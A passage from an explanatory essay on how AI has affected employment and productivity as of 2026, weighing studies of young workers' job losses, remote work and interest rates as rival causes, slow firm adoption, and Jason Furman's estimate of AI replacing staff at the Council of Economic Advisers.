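1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%.

The same measure was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

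*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, distinguishes tacit knowledge from codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and risen among experienced workers in those that rely on tacit knowledge. If AI caused this pattern, the critics are right that tacit knowledge still protects some work, but AI has also reduced demand for junior staff even though it lacks that knowledge.

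The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They have also changed their main measure. Earlier versions emphasized estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring, which showed declines of 13% and then 16%. After improvements to the data, those estimates still show declines but depend more on how the researchers do the analysis.

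In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at unemployment instead, using the government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, gives their figure for graduates aged 22 to 25 as 7.3%. The summer average had ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in recent graduates' unemployment compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

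Both studies could be right. If a graduate can't find a programming job and becomes a restaurant manager instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is no higher. Fairlie and Wu also had only three months of data for 2026, so they could have missed a modest effect.

### Is AI or remote work responsible?

The Harvard economist David Deming suspects that remote work is behind the decline in junior hiring, which he says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) began about six months before ChatGPT came out. OPB also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment and that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely. One possible reason is that junior staff are harder to train remotely, according to research cited in *Helping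 People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).

Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence linking graduate unemployment in 2026 to remote work. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research in which the apparent effect of AI weakened considerably in some settings once researchers accounted for remote work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work.

The two causes are hard to separate because many of the same desk jobs suit both AI and remote work. Remote work may also have led to AI adoption. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes a finding that firms that moved further toward remote work during the pandemic later mentioned AI slightly more often in job advertisements. This may be because remote colleagues have to write down what they used to explain in person, which also makes it easier to give the work to AI. If so, these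 written explanations could have supplied some of the context that Patel says models can't pick up on the job.

A weaker economy is another possible cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in AI-exposed occupations. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) likewise finds that the deterioration in these jobs began too early for AI to have caused much of it.

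Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later decline is new. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Their best evidence is probably that the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, since neither remote work nor interest rates would obviously produce that pattern. AI is therefore probably part of the cause, but nobody has reliably measured its share. In a review, Brookings calls it premature to claim that AI has harmed particular groups of workers.

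### Why total employment has held up

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) argues that forecasts of mass job losses often confuse tasks with jobs. It suggests that forecasters first ask whether a task can be separated from the rest of the job, what keeps a person involved and whether new tasks appear. For example, American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet some hospitals and imaging centers have had backlogs of more than a month because they are short of radiologists.

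In DT Next's *Broken Doomsday*, the economist Luis Garicano, who coauthored a book the article draws on, explains why tasks can be hard to separate. A family doctor has to discuss a diagnosis with the patient and carry out the treatment with nurses, and she must understand the diagnosis to do this well. Even if AI diagnosed diseases perfectly, she would still have to work through much of the case herself. Garicano also expects people to keep jobs in which somebody must be accountable for the result.

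Neither reason depends on AI lacking causal reasoning or a world model. A hospital can hold a doctor responsible for a mistake, and better reasoning would not by itself make software responsible in the same way. Employment can also stay stable while productivity rises a lot, if people get more done.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

Small effects on output could mean that AI lacks a necessary ability, that firms are slow to adopt it, or that statistics miss the gains. Only the first explanation would support the claim that transformative impact requires the abilities critics say AI lacks. The explanations lead to different predictions about the firms that use AI most.

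| Explanation | What should happen to the heaviest users |
|---|---|
| Missing ability | They get stuck on the same tasks, however much they spend on training and reorganization |
| Slow adoption | They pull ahead of their rivals as they reorganize, even without a better model |
| Gains that statistics miss | They do more or better work per employee, but their sales and measured output don't rise to match |

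If firms got stuck partway through automating their work, that would support the critics only if the remaining tasks needed the ability AI is said to lack. Firms could also get stuck because the law requires a person's signature or customers want to talk to a person.

Several findings point to slow adoption. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that AI could automate or assist with 41% of all work tasks. But only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, he says in Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026). He suggests that faulty data and poor training may be to blame, and says employees use AI "like glorified Google". His 41% estimate comes from an AI model he developed with the research arm of Accenture, a consulting firm, and doesn't separate tasks AI could automate from those it could only assist with.

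AI's test scores have also risen much faster than adoption. On GDPval, the test of single office tasks, the best score was 47.6% at launch in 2025, and Tawil reports 83% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The Census Bureau's adoption figure stayed between 17% and 20% that winter and spring. If weak performance on such tasks were the main obstacle, adoption should probably have risen faster, though firms may need more time to respond. Critics can also reply that GDPval leaves out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, which may be what firms need.

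In the PYMNTS survey, revenue grew in 2025 at 68% of the small businesses that used AI frequently, 43% of those that used it occasionally and 37% of those that rarely or never did. We would expect this pattern if slow adoption were limiting AI's economic impact, but growing businesses may also have more money for AI and more work for it to do. The figures also don't show whether the frequent users' lead is widening.

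Other evidence looks more like firms getting stuck on the same tasks. Garicano reports that between May 2022 and May 2025, the number of American computer programmers, who write code, fell by 30%, while the number of software developers, who also work out what users need, rose by 10%. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, writes in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (2026) that AI does not systematically handle every task in any job. But neither observation identifies an ability that AI lacks, and Garicano's figures start before ChatGPT was released.

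AI companies are probably among the heaviest users of AI, and they have kept finding more work to hand over to it. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads a fast-growing share of its research and development. But its models improved over the same period, so they may have gained abilities that earlier versions lacked. A fairer test would follow firms that kept the same model for a year and record which tasks they still couldn't hand over.

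The statistics probably do miss some gains. Frequent users in the PYMNTS survey estimated that they saved the equivalent of 16% of revenue by using AI instead of outside help, but lost 7% because customers used AI instead of buying from them. If a couple write a simple will with AI instead of paying a lawyer $500, they may be just as well off, but measured output falls by $500 until they spend the money on something else. The survey relies on owners' estimates, though, and doesn't show how much output the national accounts miss.

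Better data on firms would still be hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that firms that choose to adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect their results. A well-managed firm, for example, might adopt AI early and outgrow its rivals for reasons unrelated to AI. Firms' own explanations do not help much either. According to TechInformed, early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries.

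Slow adoption is currently the best-supported explanation, but it isn't entirely separate from missing abilities. Patel takes firms' hesitation as a sign that AI lacks something. He may be right that AI would spread faster if it learned a firm's habits by itself. But if firms can get similar results by training staff and writing down what the system needs to know, continual learning would make adoption cheaper but wouldn't be necessary for it. Garicano writes that Anthropic is training 10,000 engineers to help customers find uses for Claude, which suggests the company considers this work worth paying for.

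### Could ten people replace thirty-five?

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017, has described what much deeper adoption might look like in one office. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, claims that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did. If "most" means 80%, each person would produce

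0.8 × 35 / 10 = 2.8

times as much as before.

As a junior member of the council's staff in the 1990s, Furman wrote short analyses, tracked economic data and helped draft speeches. He thinks AI could do 95% of that job if senior economists directed it. It could not do his later job as chair, which was largely briefing the president, testifying to Congress and attending meetings. He also thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, are safer than some senior economists at his old office. The junior staff there have similar backgrounds but spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions.

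If he is right, a lack of causal reasoning doesn't prevent AI from doing most of the office's analysis. Economists use causal reasoning all the time, for instance to estimate how a higher minimum wage would affect employment. Either AI now has enough of this ability for the council's work, or it can produce the results another way.

But Furman's claim is a judgment that nobody has tested by running the council with ten people, and he says his post contains "almost no data". Many of his friends and former colleagues reacted negatively to an earlier version of the claim. He also distinguishes reproducing what the council did from deciding what it should do next, which may depend more on people. Even if he is right about the council, most employers do not mainly produce economic analysis.

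### What the figures can show about each level

The figures don't show that AI has reached level 1. That would take at least a decade of faster productivity growth, and ChatGPT is only four years old. Weak growth so far would not rule out level 1 either. Doug Elmendorf, an economist and former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette that AI's effects on jobs so far have "very little predictive power" for its effects in five to fifteen years.

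AI has almost certainly not reached level 2, though none of these surveys measures the share of cognitive work it does. In late 2025, about three in five people did not use generative AI for work. Even if all the users had office jobs, AI would have had to do more than half of their work to do half of all cognitive work. The shortfall in young workers' employment doesn't show whether AI has reached level 2, because employment figures don't measure how much work AI does.

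The data can't yet address level 3, since even a sudden jump in growth next year could turn out to be a one-time gain.
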